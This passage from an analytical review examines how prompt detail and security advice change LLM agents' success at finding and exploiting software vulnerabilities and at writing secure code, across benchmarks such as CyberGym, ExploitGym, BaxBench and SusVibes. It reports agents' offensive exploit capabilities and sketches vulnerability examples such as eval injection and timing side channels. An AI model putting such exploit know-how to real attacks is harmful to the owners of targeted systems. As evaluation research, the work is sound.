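| Custom agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2 | 27 |
| Custom agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 16 |
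| Custom agent with DeepSeek-R1 | 1 | 15 |
| Custom agent with GPT-4.1 | 0 | 22 |
| Custom agent with o3 | 0 | 15 |

Altogether, the agents succeeded in 13 of 320 cases without information and 150 with the full report, but the task also changed. Without information, an agent could succeed by demonstrating any known vulnerability in that version of the software. With the report, it had to achieve one specified result, and it received the program that checked for that result and any other details it needed.

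The agents' ranking also changed with the amount of information they had. Codex with o3 led by only three tasks when the agents had no information, and three agents overtook it when they had the full report. Refusals may explain part of this change, because Codex with o3 declined to continue for safety reasons 14.1% of the time, while most of the other agents never did.

Zhang and colleagues report that the vulnerabilities the agents found were worth $9,700 in total rewards without information and $18,705 with the CWE alone. The hint can't have raised the total by making the agents more suspicious, because a success required a working attack. But individual rewards ranged from $10 to $30,485, so the agents didn't necessarily find twice as many vulnerabilities when the total value nearly doubled.

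Zhang and colleagues note that there are fewer than 1,000 CWE entries, so a user could in principle try each one as a hint. The agent without a hint should then get the same number of attempts, as with the WordPress plugins.

### Location first, then type

In *CyberGym*, the first step gives the location and type together. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) separates them in one of its two sets of tasks. Its agents attack running systems without receiving the source code. One set has 110 vulnerabilities in 15 web applications, and the other has eight simulated company networks with 156 computers.

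| Level | Web applications | Company networks |
|---:|---|---|
| 0 | Address of the application | Address of the entry point |
| 1 | Level 0 plus the addresses of the vulnerable pages | Level 0 plus the layout of the network |
| 2 | Level 1 plus the type of vulnerability at each address | Level 1 plus CVE numbers, details of weaknesses or other hints |

For the web applications, level 1 adds only locations to level 0, and level 2 adds only types. The additions are less clear-cut for the networks, since level 2 can include anything from a CVE number to where someone left a password.

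Telling agents which pages were vulnerable raised success rates by up to 21.8 percentage points. Liu and colleagues found that agents most often failed because they never reached the vulnerable page. Without hints, GPT-5.5 found 35% of the vulnerabilities two interactions away from the starting page, but only 11% of those six away. The agents had a limit of 150 steps per application, so a list of vulnerable pages' addresses also left them more steps for testing each page.

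The next table compares how much hints and repeated attempts helped GPT-5.5, the best of the six models. The model ran in Codex.

| Tasks | Average attempt, no hints | Any of three attempts, no hints | Average attempt, more concrete hints |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Web applications | 16.1% | 28.2% | 33.0% |
| Company networks | 31.7% | 43.9% | 46.3% |

Three attempts without hints succeeded almost as often as a single attempt with them. Some single-run failures that seem to come from missing information are therefore due to run-to-run variation, since the agent could sometimes find the vulnerability without hints. However, three attempts cost about three times as much as one, and repetition could also help an agent with hints.

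### Information that experimenters can switch on and off

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) contains 898 tasks in which an agent must turn a known vulnerability into a working attack. Besides the code, experimenters can give the agent an input that triggers the fault, a description, and the patch. They can include or withhold each one separately, which allows eight combinations, whereas fixed levels always add information in the same order. By default, the agent receives the input and the description but not the patch.

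This design could measure how much the patch helps with and without a description, much as Camporese and Massacci's four templates would for repair. But Wang, Schiller and colleagues' main experiments used only the default information and compared results with the software's standard defences on and off. With the defences off, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 157 tasks and GPT-5.5 in 120. By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber had reached 48.5%, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 48.5% on ExploitGym* (2026). These scores track the models' progress but don't measure how much each piece of information helps.

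CyberGym asks the agent to produce the input that triggers the fault, while ExploitGym provides that input as part of the task. A detail level is therefore meaningful only for a particular task, and "level 1" can mean very different amounts of help in two benchmarks.

An agent may also ignore the information it receives. GPT-5.5 broke into the target in 210 of the ExploitGym tasks, but in 90 of them it used a different vulnerability from the one in the prompt. Wang, Schiller and colleagues used AI judges to check which vulnerability the agent had used, and counted only the other 120 tasks as successes. Without this check, the score would also have included attacks using vulnerabilities the agent found on its own.

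## How the request affects the security of generated code

A request for new code can vary in how completely it describes the function and whether it includes security advice, and both matter for security. The web shop's developer could specify what the customer search takes in, what it returns and what happens when nobody matches, without mentioning security. Or the developer could write a one-line request without those details and add "avoid SQL injection".

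Models tend to write safer code when the request describes more completely what the code should do, though the main experiment on this also changed other aspects of the request. Adding security advice to the request lowers the share of working programs that an attacker can exploit, but it can also lower the number of programs that work.

### From complete requests to vague ones

Wang and colleagues gave the CWE-BENCH-PYTHON prompts to ten models. The prompts range from an expert's complete request (L0) to a novice's vague one (L3), and none contains security advice. Six of the models were open, including CodeQwen1.5-7B, Qwen3-32B and Kimi K2. The other four were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok-3 and Claude Sonnet 4.

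The security assessment used a checklist for each of the 33 weaknesses, covering risky functions, unsafe designs and typical attacks. An automated reviewer compared each program with the checklist for its task, and the program counted as vulnerable if the reviewer's confidence in a defect was above 0.9. The reviewer's judgment is weaker evidence than a successful attack on the running program, which CWEval requires.

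The table shows the share of programs with a vulnerability, averaged over the models. The last row is the plain average of the eight categories.

| Weakness category | L0 | L1 | L2 | L3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Access control (CWE-284) | 13.6% | 15.0% | 27.8% | 49.8% |
| Control of resources (CWE-664) | 18.4% | 27.9% | 24.4% | 34.6% |
| Calculation (CWE-682) | 4.8% | 4.6% | 4.8% | 4.4% |
| Control flow (CWE-691) | 14.8% | 18.8% | 22.0% | 36.4% |
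| Protection mechanisms, such as encryption (CWE-693) | 31.9% | 32.4% | 35.5% | 38.0% |
| Comparison (CWE-697) | 11.3% | 12.3% | 10.0% | 18.1% |
| Exceptional conditions (CWE-703) | 23.1% | 26.9% | 32.7% | 58.6% |
| Neutralising input and output (CWE-707) | 31.3% | 32.6% | 27.1% | 30.8% |
| Average | 18.6% | 21.3% | 23.0% | 33.8% |

The average rate rose by 15 percentage points from L0 to L3, and about 70% of that increase came between L2 and L3. Access control and exceptional conditions accounted for almost three fifths of the increase. Calculation errors stayed rare at every level, and the rate for CWE-707, the category that includes SQL injection, was about the same at L3 as at L0.

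Rewording can't explain the large rises. Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with two reworded versions of every prompt, and no category's rate at any level differed by more than six points between the three versions, while the rate for access control rose by 36 points. Most of the changes from L0 to L1 are within six points, however, so there is little evidence that slightly incomplete requests make the code less secure.

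Wang and colleagues report that the trend held for all ten models and was steeper for larger models that write better code. They also found that CodeQwen1.5-7B, a small model, wrote much more secure code than Claude Sonnet 4. This is surprising, and may be partly due to how they treated broken programs. They write that they excluded programs that didn't work, because a program that does nothing useful often has no vulnerability either.

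Yet the published rates are all consistent with the same number of programs at every level of specificity. The four access-control rates, for example, are exactly 87, 96, 178 and 319 out of 640. Either every program worked, even with the vaguest requests, or the researchers replaced the failures or left them in the count. If they left them in, a weak model could look secure because much of its code was broken.

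### What else changes between L0 and L3

Clarity and consistency decline along with completeness across the levels, and the vague prompts need filler to match the others in length.

Contradictions make it hard to tell how much of the rise is due to missing information, because they appear only at L3, where most of the rise occurs. A model may drop a check to satisfy two conflicting requirements. Testing L3 prompts with gaps but no contradictions would separate the two effects. Akli and colleagues introduced one defect at a time, but they measured only correctness.

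Wang and colleagues attribute the rise to unsafe assumptions by the model. They argue that when a request leaves a gap, the model fills it with the most direct code that runs, which is often not the safest. They think protection mechanisms depend less on the request because the model mainly has to recall the right library or pattern.

By contrast, models wrote slightly safer code for CWE-707 at L2 than at L0. The researchers suggest that clear instructions led the models to a simple but insecure solution, such as joining a user's text directly to a command. Elsewhere, they give the same shortcut as an example of what models do with vague requests. Using it to explain both a rise and a fall in security makes the explanation hard to test, and the researchers did not examine how the models arrived at their assumptions.

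A simpler explanation for the two categories with the largest rises is that a vague request can omit the requirement that a reviewer checks. For example, a complete request for the web shop might include the rule that customers can view only their own orders, while a vague request might mention only that people want to look up orders by number. A program without the ownership check meets the vague request, but a reviewer would mark the missing check as an access-control flaw. The flaw doesn't necessarily mean that the model made a worse guess.

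The same may be true of exceptional conditions, because the L2 prompts leave out input checks and error handling. Much of the security result may therefore parallel Akli and colleagues' finding on HumanEval, where programs failed tests of requirements missing from the prompt.

The practical conclusion for developers is similar under either explanation. If a function has to restrict access or handle bad input, including those rules in the request makes the code more likely to follow them. The experiment gives much weaker evidence that a fuller description of the search function would prevent SQL injection.

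### Step-by-step reasoning and self-correction

Wang and colleagues also tried two ways of making the code safer. In one, the model reasoned step by step before deciding on the code. In the other, it wrote the code, reviewed it in the role of a security expert, and produced a corrected version. The table shows the unweighted average of the vulnerability rates in the eight categories.

| Method | L0 | L1 | L2 | L3 |
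|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original prompt | 18.6% | 21.3% | 23.0% | 33.8% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 16.6% | 18.5% | 20.1% | 28.9% |
| Self-correction | 15.5% | 17.0% | 18.4% | 27.2% |

Both methods lowered the average at every level, but neither made up for a poor request. Even with self-correction, the L3 rate was well above the L0 rate without it.

Self-correction helped most in categories where prompt completeness had mattered least. At L0, it reduced the vulnerability rate from 31.3% to 14.6% for improper neutralisation (CWE-707) and from 31.9% to 18.6% for protection mechanisms, but the rate for exceptional conditions rose from 23.1% to 28.6%. Models can apparently often neutralise input or store a password safely, and do so once prompted to address security.

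Both methods mention security as well as telling the model how to work. The description of the step-by-step method includes questions about protecting inputs and preventing timing attacks, and the reviewer role explicitly asks the model to look for vulnerabilities. The gains may therefore come from mentioning security, from the additional reasoning, or from both. Wang and colleagues don't report how many programs still worked after the corrections, so a fix that removed a vulnerability by breaking the program could have counted as an improvement.

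### A more precise specification in BaxBench

Attacks on running programs are a stricter test. *BAXBENCH* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) had models write complete backends, the server-side parts of web applications. Its 392 tasks combine each of 28 applications, such as a calculator, a forum and a shopping cart, with each of 14 frameworks (collections of ready-made code for building servers) across six programming languages.

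Functional tests send ordinary requests to the finished program, and attacks written by security experts try to exploit it. The attacks cover 13 types of weakness, with an average of 3.3 per application. As in CWEval, one score is the share of programs that work, and another is the share that both work and are secure, meaning every attack fails.

In one comparison, Vero and colleagues varied only the functional request. They gave three models either an ordinary description of the application or a specification in OpenAPI, a standard format for describing each request a server accepts and each response it returns. The table shows the gain from the formal specification in percentage points.

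| Model | Working programs | Working and secure programs |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +6.8 | +4.8 |
| GPT-4o | +9.3 | +3.2 |
| o3-mini | +8.1 | +2.8 |

More programs worked with the formal specification than with the ordinary description, and more were both functional and secure. But the share of working programs that withstood the attacks hardly changed. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it was about 61% with the formal specification and 59% with the ordinary description. For o3-mini, it was about 61% with the formal specification and 65% with the ordinary description. The more precise request seems to have helped the models write more working programs, some of which happened to be secure.

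This differs from the CWE-BENCH-PYTHON results, but the two experiments also varied different things. The ordinary descriptions were transcriptions of the formal specifications, so they contained much of the same information in another format, without the large gaps and contradictions of an L3 request.

### Three amounts of security advice

The main prompts in BaxBench describe the application without mentioning security. Vero and colleagues compared them with two other versions. One adds a general reminder to "follow best practices for security and avoid common vulnerabilities". The other adds the same reminder and lists the types of weakness that the attacks will test for, with MITRE's description of each.

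Security advice in a prompt can change the program a model writes. One example is a calculator that receives a calculation as text, such as "1 + 2*3", and returns the result. The easiest solution is to pass the text to Python's `eval`, which runs it as code, so an attacker can send a command instead of a calculation. Qwen2.5 72B used `eval` when the prompt contained no security advice, and an attack made the server run a command and return its output.

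When given the security advice, the same model wrote a program that splits the text into numbers and operations and accepts only those on a list of allowed operations. The second program is safer but longer, and more parts of it could be wrong. If the model left out division or negative numbers, the program would reject valid calculations and fail the functional tests.

The next table shows the results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, on 351 of the tasks. Vero and colleagues ran it on its own and as an agent in OpenHands, where it could run and revise its code. The last column shows the share of working programs that an attack exploited.

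| Setup | Security advice | Working | Working and secure | Insecure share of working programs |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Model alone | None | 53.6% | 32.9% | 39% |
| Model alone | General reminder | 45.5% | 34.5% | 24% |
| Model alone | Oracle list | 41.0% | 35.4% | 14% |
| Agent | None | 59.5% | 31.8% | 47% |
| Agent | General reminder | 47.7% | 35.1% | 26% |
| Agent | Oracle list | 45.9% | 39.0% | 15% |

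The three reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, improved considerably with the general reminder alone, while models without extended reasoning did not improve significantly. Every model in the comparison produced its highest share of programs that were both working and secure when given the oracle list. The list usually reduced the number of working programs, but much less for the reasoning models than for the others.

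Results also differed between applications. For the forum and a program that stores log messages, advice turned mostly insecure programs into mostly secure ones. Vero and colleagues conclude that the models could write these programs securely but didn't account for security unless prompted to.

### Safer programs, but fewer that work

A large improvement in security can barely change the joint score if fewer programs work, as the results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet show. Of 1,000 programs written without advice, 536 work, but 207 of those are insecure. With the oracle list, 410 work and only 56 of those are insecure. The number of programs that both work and are secure rises only from 329 to 354, so the joint score rises by 2.5 percentage points.

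These totals don't show what happened to individual programs. Advice may have made many insecure programs secure while breaking others that were already secure. Or it may mainly have broken insecure programs, which would lower the insecure share without producing much secure code.

Longer code explains at most some of the failures. Vero and colleagues compared secure and insecure working programs for the same tasks and found that the secure ones were about 5% longer on average, and 15% longer for the calculator task. Additional checks can reject valid input or return the wrong error code. The security advice also makes the prompt longer, and nobody tested whether an equally long addition on another subject would have broken as many programs.

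A joint score counts a broken program and an insecure one as equal failures, but a developer may not consider them equally bad. Functional tests reveal when a program is broken, so the developer can ask for another, but they don't reveal vulnerabilities. For a developer who accepts the first program that passes the tests, the fall in the insecure share from 39% to 14% matters more than the small rise in the joint score.

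The list raised the agent's joint score by 7.2 points, compared with 2.5 for the model alone, perhaps because the agent could run the program and repair what the security checks had broken. Without advice, the agent wrote more working programs than the model alone, but slightly fewer that were both working and secure.

### Agents adding features to real projects

In BaxBench, models write programs from scratch. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested agents on existing projects in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, using SusVibes, a benchmark of 186 tasks. "Vibe coding" means having an agent write software from a description of the goal, with little review of the code.

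Each task comes from a security fix in an open-source Python project. Zhao and colleagues went back to the version before the fix, removed the vulnerable feature, and had an agent write a request for the feature that described what it should do but not the security risk. Another agent has to add the feature. The projects average 236,000 lines of code, and the developers' solutions average 175. The functional and security tests come from the developers, and the researchers revised security tests that would have accepted only one solution.

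One task asks for `verify_password`, a function in the web framework Django that checks a password against the stored version. When an account has no usable password, the secure implementation does extra work so that the check takes about as long as usual. SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a function that returned immediately in this case. It gave the right answer, but an attacker could time the responses to find out which usernames exist.

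Zhao and colleagues compared the standard setup, which already included a general reminder to consider security, with two kinds of more specific advice. In the self-selection condition, the agent received a list of all the types of weakness in the benchmark, chose those it considered relevant, and wrote the code with them in mind. In the oracle condition, the prompt gave the type of weakness that the security tests target. The table shows the results for SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4, with the number of tasks in brackets.

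| Security advice | Working | Working and secure | Insecure share of working solutions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| General reminder | 57.0% (106) | 11.8% (22) | 79% |
| Weaknesses chosen by the agent | 50.0% (93) | 14.5% (27) | 71% |
| Oracle list | 55.4% (103) | 15.1% (28) | 73% |

Specific advice raised the number of solutions that were both working and secure by five or six, but much of so small an increase could be run-to-run variation. Zhao and colleagues describe both kinds of advice as reducing functionality, but the number of working solutions fell by only three with the oracle list. The drop of 13 with self-selection is better evidence of a reduction. Every condition included a reminder, so the experiment couldn't measure how much the general reminder helped.

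Zhao and colleagues compared how many solutions were secure in each condition, counting only tasks that the agent solved correctly in all three. This prevents a condition from looking safer just because the agent failed the tasks that were hard to do securely. By this measure, self-selection did slightly better than the oracle list, but it also broke more of the solutions that had been working and secure.

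The agent chose an average of 7.2 types of weakness per task, although an average of only 1.1 were relevant, so about nine in ten of its choices were wrong. It still missed a third of the relevant types in tasks where its solution was secure, and 44% in tasks where its solution worked but was insecure. Zhao and colleagues suggest that choosing weaknesses helped the agent understand each task's risks. Considering several types may also help, even when most are irrelevant.

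With the oracle list, 73% of working solutions in SusVibes were still insecure, compared with 15% for the agent in BaxBench. The models and tests differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But many BaxBench weaknesses have a familiar remedy, such as keeping a user's text out of a database command. In the Django task, knowing that the risk concerns timing would help the agent only if it also realised which accounts would get a faster response. As with hints for finding vulnerabilities in existing code, a weakness type doesn't show where the problem will arise.

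More recent models have improved more in functionality than in security. On Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*, a leaderboard based on SusVibes, the Cursor agent with GPT-5.5 produced working solutions for 84.9% of the tasks in April 2026, but only 24.0% were also secure. Compagna (2026) later found that some newer scores were too high because agents had recalled the published fixes or found traces of them in the project files. The gap remained large after Endor Labs re-evaluated the results.

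### Security advice for 2026 models

Einstein, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SecureForge*, tested newer models, including GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with three standard prompts:

- The direct prompt asks for code.
- The "secure" prompt asks for production code with a secure design and gives examples of secure behaviour.
- The "CWE" prompt adds information about the type of weakness under test.

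Even when the prompts asked for secure code and named the weaknesses to avoid, an average of 23% of the leading models' programs had a detectable vulnerability. In 12.7% of cases, the program had a vulnerability but passed its functional tests.

The 23% is not an estimate for ordinary requests, because Einstein and colleagues built the 250 test prompts from scenarios that had already led a model to write vulnerable code. However, they had told the model that generated the scenarios to include phrases such as "ensure input is properly sanitized". Some requests may therefore contain security advice even with the direct prompt, which would make the three conditions more alike than they seem.

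They detected vulnerabilities with Semgrep, a static-analysis tool. Such tools can miss many vulnerabilities and raise many false alarms. When Vero and colleagues ran a different tool, Snyk Code, on 237 working programs written by o1, it failed to flag 64 that their attacks had exploited. It also flagged 25 that had withstood the attacks, and 16 of those warnings were false.

The three prompts serve as baselines for a method that Einstein and colleagues developed. It repeatedly revises a system prompt, using Semgrep's warnings to find which instructions reduce vulnerabilities. The resulting prompts cut the vulnerability rate by up to 48% and also improved the results of functional tests, which suggests that security advice doesn't have to make code less functional. But researchers have less reason to perfect a baseline than their own method. Semgrep also both guided the revisions and measured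 the reduction, so part of the reduction may come from models avoiding the patterns that Semgrep recognises.

### The oracle list as a reference point

An oracle list depends on knowledge that a developer doesn't normally have. For BaxBench, security experts listed possible attacks on each application and then refined the list by examining programs that people and GPT-4o had written. For SusVibes, the relevant vulnerability type comes from a flaw that the project's developers had already found and fixed, but someone asking for a new feature has no such fix to consult.

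A developer could instead use a general list, such as MITRE's list of the 25 most dangerous weakness types. It includes nine of the 13 types in BaxBench, so a web developer could anticipate many of them. But unlike the oracle list, it isn't limited to the types that matter for the application. A prompt with all 25 might distract the model or lead it to add unnecessary checks. The BaxBench experiment did not test such a prompt.

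Vero and colleagues use an oracle prompt, which lists the weaknesses to be tested, to estimate how much security prompting alone could achieve, though they call it unrealistic. It is a useful reference because a general reminder contains less information about those weaknesses. It isn't a strict limit, since a prompt could also explain how to avoid each weakness or identify which part of the program is at risk. In SusVibes, code was about as secure when the agent chose which weaknesses to consider as when it received the oracle list.

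The list is also only as complete as the attacks. In *AUTOBAXBUILDER*, von Arx, Mündler and colleagues (2025) later had GPT-5 write new attacks for the same 28 applications. The new attacks exposed vulnerabilities in more than twice as many of the working programs. In a manual check, only one of the 71 new attacks was unsound. The researchers left out attacks that exhaust the server's resources, because these often relied on limits that the specification had not set.

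One BaxBench application extracts text from zip files. Its oracle list includes path traversal, excessive use of resources and mishandled exceptional conditions, but the new attacks also test whether a user can make the server run operating-system commands. A model could address every item on the list, pass all the original tests and still write a program with that flaw.

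## Separating the effect of the prompt from the effect of the model

When two tests differ in both the model and the prompt, their results cannot show which of them made the difference. In the PATCHEVAL counts published by Wei and colleagues, GPT-4.1 repaired 50 vulnerabilities when the prompt included the exact line to fix and 43 when it did not. DeepSeek-R1 repaired 51 and 44, so it leads by one repair whenever both models get the same prompt. If only GPT-4.1 were given the line, it would lead by 50 to 44. If only DeepSeek-R1 were given it, DeepSeek-R1 would lead by 51 to 43.

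### Crossing models, prompts and problems

A crossed design gives every model every prompt for every problem, ideally several times. Neef and colleagues used one, with three runs of each combination, for their search of WordPress plugins. An experiment like this allows four comparisons:

- Each model's average over all prompts and problems shows how the models differ.
- Each prompt's average over all models and problems shows how the prompts differ.
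- If the gap between two prompts changes from one model to another, there is an interaction between prompt and model.
- Repeated runs of the same model, prompt and problem show the run-to-run variation.

Without repeated runs, an experimenter can't distinguish an interaction between model and prompt from run-to-run variation. A model may do unusually well with one prompt because the prompt suits it, or by chance. Wei and colleagues tested three models with each of four versions of the location field, but ran each combination only once.

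### Splitting the variance of a score

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of the variation in a model's results comes from the wording of the prompt. The earlier index, POSIX, tracks changes in the probability of a response. *Brittlebench* uses only the correctness of the answer, so it also works for commercial models that don't reveal their probabilities.

Let *Y* be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. It depends on the problem *D*, the version of the prompt *P* and the run *R*. The variance of *Y* then has three parts:

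$$\operatorname{Var}(Y)=\operatorname{Var}_D\big(\mathbb{E}_{P,R}[Y\mid D]\big)+\mathbb{E}_D\big[\operatorname{Var}_P(\mathbb{E}_R[Y\mid D,P])\big]+\mathbb{E}_{D,P}\big[\operatorname{Var}_R(Y\mid D,P)\big]$$

1. **Problem difficulty.** Take the model's average result on each problem, over all prompts and runs, and calculate how much these averages vary between problems.
2. **Prompt.** For one problem, take the average result with each prompt and calculate how much these averages vary. Then average over the problems.
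3. **Run-to-run variation.** For one problem and one prompt, calculate how much the results of repeated runs vary. Then average over all combinations.

The formula follows from applying the law of total variance twice. Under this law, the variance of a set of results equals the variance of the group averages plus the average variance within the groups. The first application separates the variance due to runs from the rest, and the second separates the variance due to problems from the variance due to prompts.

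The next table shows invented success rates over many runs for four problems and two wordings.

| Problem | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | What happens |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| A | 100% | 100% | The model always succeeds |
| B | 50% | 50% | Success is random, whatever the wording |
| C | 100% | 0% | Success depends on the wording |
| D | 0% | 0% | The model always fails |

The total variance is 0.25. Problem difficulty accounts for 0.125, the prompt for 0.0625 (all from problem C) and run-to-run variation for 0.0625 (all from problem B).

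Now suppose the experimenter runs each wording only once. Half the time, problem B will succeed with one wording and fail with the other, which looks the same as problem C. The calculated prompt term is then 0.125, twice its true value. Romanou and colleagues ran each version of a prompt once, so they treat their prompt term as an upper bound. They tried to limit the error by reducing the randomness in the models' answers, but commercial models' answers can still vary at the lowest setting.

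### What Brittlebench found

Romanou and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 and six open-weight models from the Llama and Qwen families on six multiple-choice benchmarks. They made 15 kinds of change to the prompts, including typos, split words, extra quotation marks, personas and paraphrases. Differences in the prompt accounted for about half the variance for most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter for the two commercial models. The share was similar for large and small open-weight models.

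A single kind of change to the prompt altered the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases, though often only slightly. The rank correlation with the original order averaged 0.91 for extra spaces around punctuation and 0.63 for blank lines before and after the question. Swapping two neighbours in a ranking of six gives a correlation of 0.94, so the extra spaces typically changed the order little more than one such swap would.

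A finding that the prompt accounts for half the variance is also easy to misread, because the prompt's share depends on how much results vary for other reasons. Suppose one model solves 90% of problems with every wording and the other 10% with half the wordings. A second model always solves 45%, never solves another 45%, and solves the last 10% with half the wordings. Wording affects one problem in ten for both models, but the prompt's share of the variance is 53% for the first and 10% for the second, because the first model's results vary much less from problem to problem. Romanou and colleagues similarly suggest that prompt shares are high on two of their benchmarks, MMLU and GPQA, because many models are now about equally competent on these questions, which leaves sensitivity to wording as the main difference.

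The shares don't cover programming, although Romanou and colleagues also tested two of the models on HumanEval. Typos, split words and similar changes cut Qwen3-32B's score from 37.2% to 0.9% and Llama 3.3 70B's from 47.6% to 1.8%. The models copied the errors into their programs, writing `numbe r` for `number`, so the programs no longer ran. The changes were heavy, with each word having a 50% chance of getting a typo at the standard setting. The milder typing and layout errors that Akli and colleagues introduced lowered HumanEval scores by only 1.5 points on average. Romanou and colleagues checked only the multiple-choice questions to see whether the changes preserved meaning, and a broken name in a programming prompt arguably changes the task.

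### From one model to several

Romanou and colleagues calculate the split separately for each model, so it doesn't show how the models differ. Suppose two models are sensitive to the wording of the same problems, but of four wordings, one model solves them only with wordings 1 and 2 and the other only with wordings 3 and 4. Their splits are identical, yet each model outperforms the other on half the wordings. Only a prompt-by-prompt comparison of the models would show this difference.

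The prompt term can be large even when all prompts have the same average score, because gains on some problems can offset losses on others.

The same formula works when the prompts differ in detail instead of wording. The prompt term then depends heavily on the detail levels the experimenter chooses. Prompts that range from no description to a full one will produce a larger term than prompts that differ by one sentence. Romanou and colleagues make the same point about their own scores, which would rise with a harsher set of changes. With several wordings at each detail level, the experimenter can also separate the effect of detail from the effect of wording.

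*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) recommends a more general tool, the generalized linear mixed model. This kind of regression can estimate the abilities of several language models and the difficulty of each question together. It can also split the variance into differences between questions and inconsistency in answers to the same question.

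NIST's *New Report*, a summary of this work, gives an example in which a group of models averaged about 83% both on questions about simple tables and on questions about whether arguments were logically valid. The averages did not show that the models answered each table question more consistently than each logic question, or that their performance varied more across the table questions. The method needs more assumptions than simple averages do, but evaluators can check some of them against the data.

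### A worked example with repair counts

The PATCHEVAL location experiment is small enough to analyse with simple arithmetic. The table shows the number of successful repairs out of 230, with the number expected if the model and the location each had a fixed effect and did not interact in brackets.

| Model | No line | Exact line | Line within five | Line further off | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
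| GPT-4.1 | 43 (41.3) | 50 (49.3) | 41 (41.9) | 36 (37.6) | 42.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52 (52.3) | 62 (60.3) | 51 (52.9) | 49 (48.6) | 53.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44 (45.5) | 51 (53.5) | 49 (46.2) | 43 (41.8) | 46.8 |
| Average | 46.3 | 54.3 | 47.0 | 42.7 | 47.6 |

The model averages range from 42.5 to 53.5 repairs, a spread of 11.0, and the location averages range from 42.7 to 54.3, a spread of 11.7. In this experiment, changing the location field therefore affected the number of repairs about as much as changing the model did.

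To get an expected value, add the model's average to the location's average and subtract the overall average. For DeepSeek-R1 with a line within five of the right one, this gives

$$46.75+47.00-47.58\approx 46.2.$$

The model made 49 repairs, 2.8 more than expected, which is the largest departure in the table. Differences between models account for 50% of the variance among the 12 counts, differences between locations for 44%, and the departures for the remaining 6%. These shares aren't comparable with Brittlebench's, which describe the variation among individual answers instead of totals.

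The departures are too small to be good evidence of an interaction. If a model repairs each vulnerability independently with a probability of 20%, the expected count is 46 and the standard error is

$$\sqrt{230\times0.2\times0.8}\approx 6.1.$$

A departure of 2.8 is less than half of that. An interaction is also harder to detect than a simple difference, because it involves at least four counts. When given a line within five lines of the correct one, DeepSeek-R1 made five more repairs than when given no line, and GPT-4.1 made two fewer. The two changes differ by seven, but if the four counts were independent, the standard error of that difference would be about 12.

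The counts aren't independent, because every model attempted the same 230 vulnerabilities with every prompt. Paired results for each vulnerability could therefore reveal smaller differences than the totals can. For example, GPT-4.1 made seven more repairs with the exact line than without it. The published table is compatible with it having gained seven repairs and lost none, or having gained 27 and lost 20. If gains and losses were equally likely, a result as one-sided as the first would occur less than 2% of the time, while the second could easily be due to chance.

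The near-equal spreads also depend on what Wei and colleagues chose to compare. Without the prompt that pointed to a distant line, the location spread would fall from 11.7 repairs to 8.0. The models were the three best of ten, and they differed by nine repairs on the standard prompt, compared with 18 for all ten. With a wider range of models, the model would probably have mattered more than the location.

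### When the effect of a prompt depends on the model

Other results from PATCHEVAL show an interaction between model and prompting method that is too large to dismiss as noise. DeepSeek-V3 and o3 repaired almost the same number of vulnerabilities with the standard prompt, 41 and 40. When they could revise their patches after seeing the test results, DeepSeek-V3 reached 65 and o3 reached 113. An experimenter who tested only one of these conditions would not see that o3's advantage depends on feedback.

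Withholding the background knowledge also affected some models more than others, though the differences are small enough to be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro made eight more repairs than DeepSeek-R1 with the knowledge and one fewer without it. GPT-4.1 made three more repairs than o3 with the knowledge and six fewer without it.

In code generation, the performance gap between a large and a small model can depend on both the prompt and the task. Zi and colleagues compared the 14-billion and 1.5-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Coder. The table shows the larger model's lead in pass@1 with the original prompts and with prompts containing a random 80% of the paragraphs from the full descriptions.

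| Benchmark | Original prompts | 80% of the paragraphs |
|---|---:|---:|
| HumanEval | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| ParEval, single-threaded | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| ParEval-OpenMP | 0.37 | 0.34 |

At the same detail setting, the larger model's lead was 0.16 on HumanEval and 0.34 on the OpenMP tasks, which is an interaction between model and task. Switching between these two kinds of prompt hardly changed the lead. A claim such as "the larger model is 16 points better" therefore needs to name the benchmark even more than the prompt.

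An interaction between prompt and model can also depend partly on how improvement is measured. If a better prompt raises a weak model's score from 50% to 60% and a strong model's from 90% to 95%, the weak model gains more percentage points, but the strong model eliminates half of its failures and the weak one only a fifth. A reversal in the models' ranking when the prompt changes is stronger evidence of an interaction, because it appears on either measure.

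Neef and colleagues found an apparent interaction of this stronger kind, since Claude did best with the two prompts that named the type of vulnerability and MiniMax did worst with one of them. However, with only 12 attempts per model and prompt, some prompt will score highest by luck.

Repeating an experiment on new problems is a good way to test whether one prompt is really better than another. In Zibaeirad and Vieira's comparison of detection prompts, Gemma 2 was seven points more accurate when it only recorded its reasoning (Think) than when it also had to verify its findings (Think & Verify). They also tested the models on vulnerabilities discovered in 2025, after the models' training had ended. There the order reversed, and Gemma 2 scored 57.5% with Think and 62.5% with Think & Verify. All the scores on the newer set are multiples of five percentage points, which suggests that it had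 only about 20 vulnerabilities. Results from such a small set can't prove that the original difference was a fluke, but they don't support advising that Gemma 2 skip verification.

### What a crossed design leaves mixed together

The same prompts can suit some models better than others. Zi and colleagues adjusted some of their full descriptions to suit Qwen2.5-Coder-14B. If another model had gained less from the extra detail, the cause might have been a weakness in that model or a poor fit between it and the adjusted descriptions. The adjustments probably don't explain why the 14B model's lead was larger on ParEval, because the lead was about as large with the original prompts, which nobody had adjusted for it.

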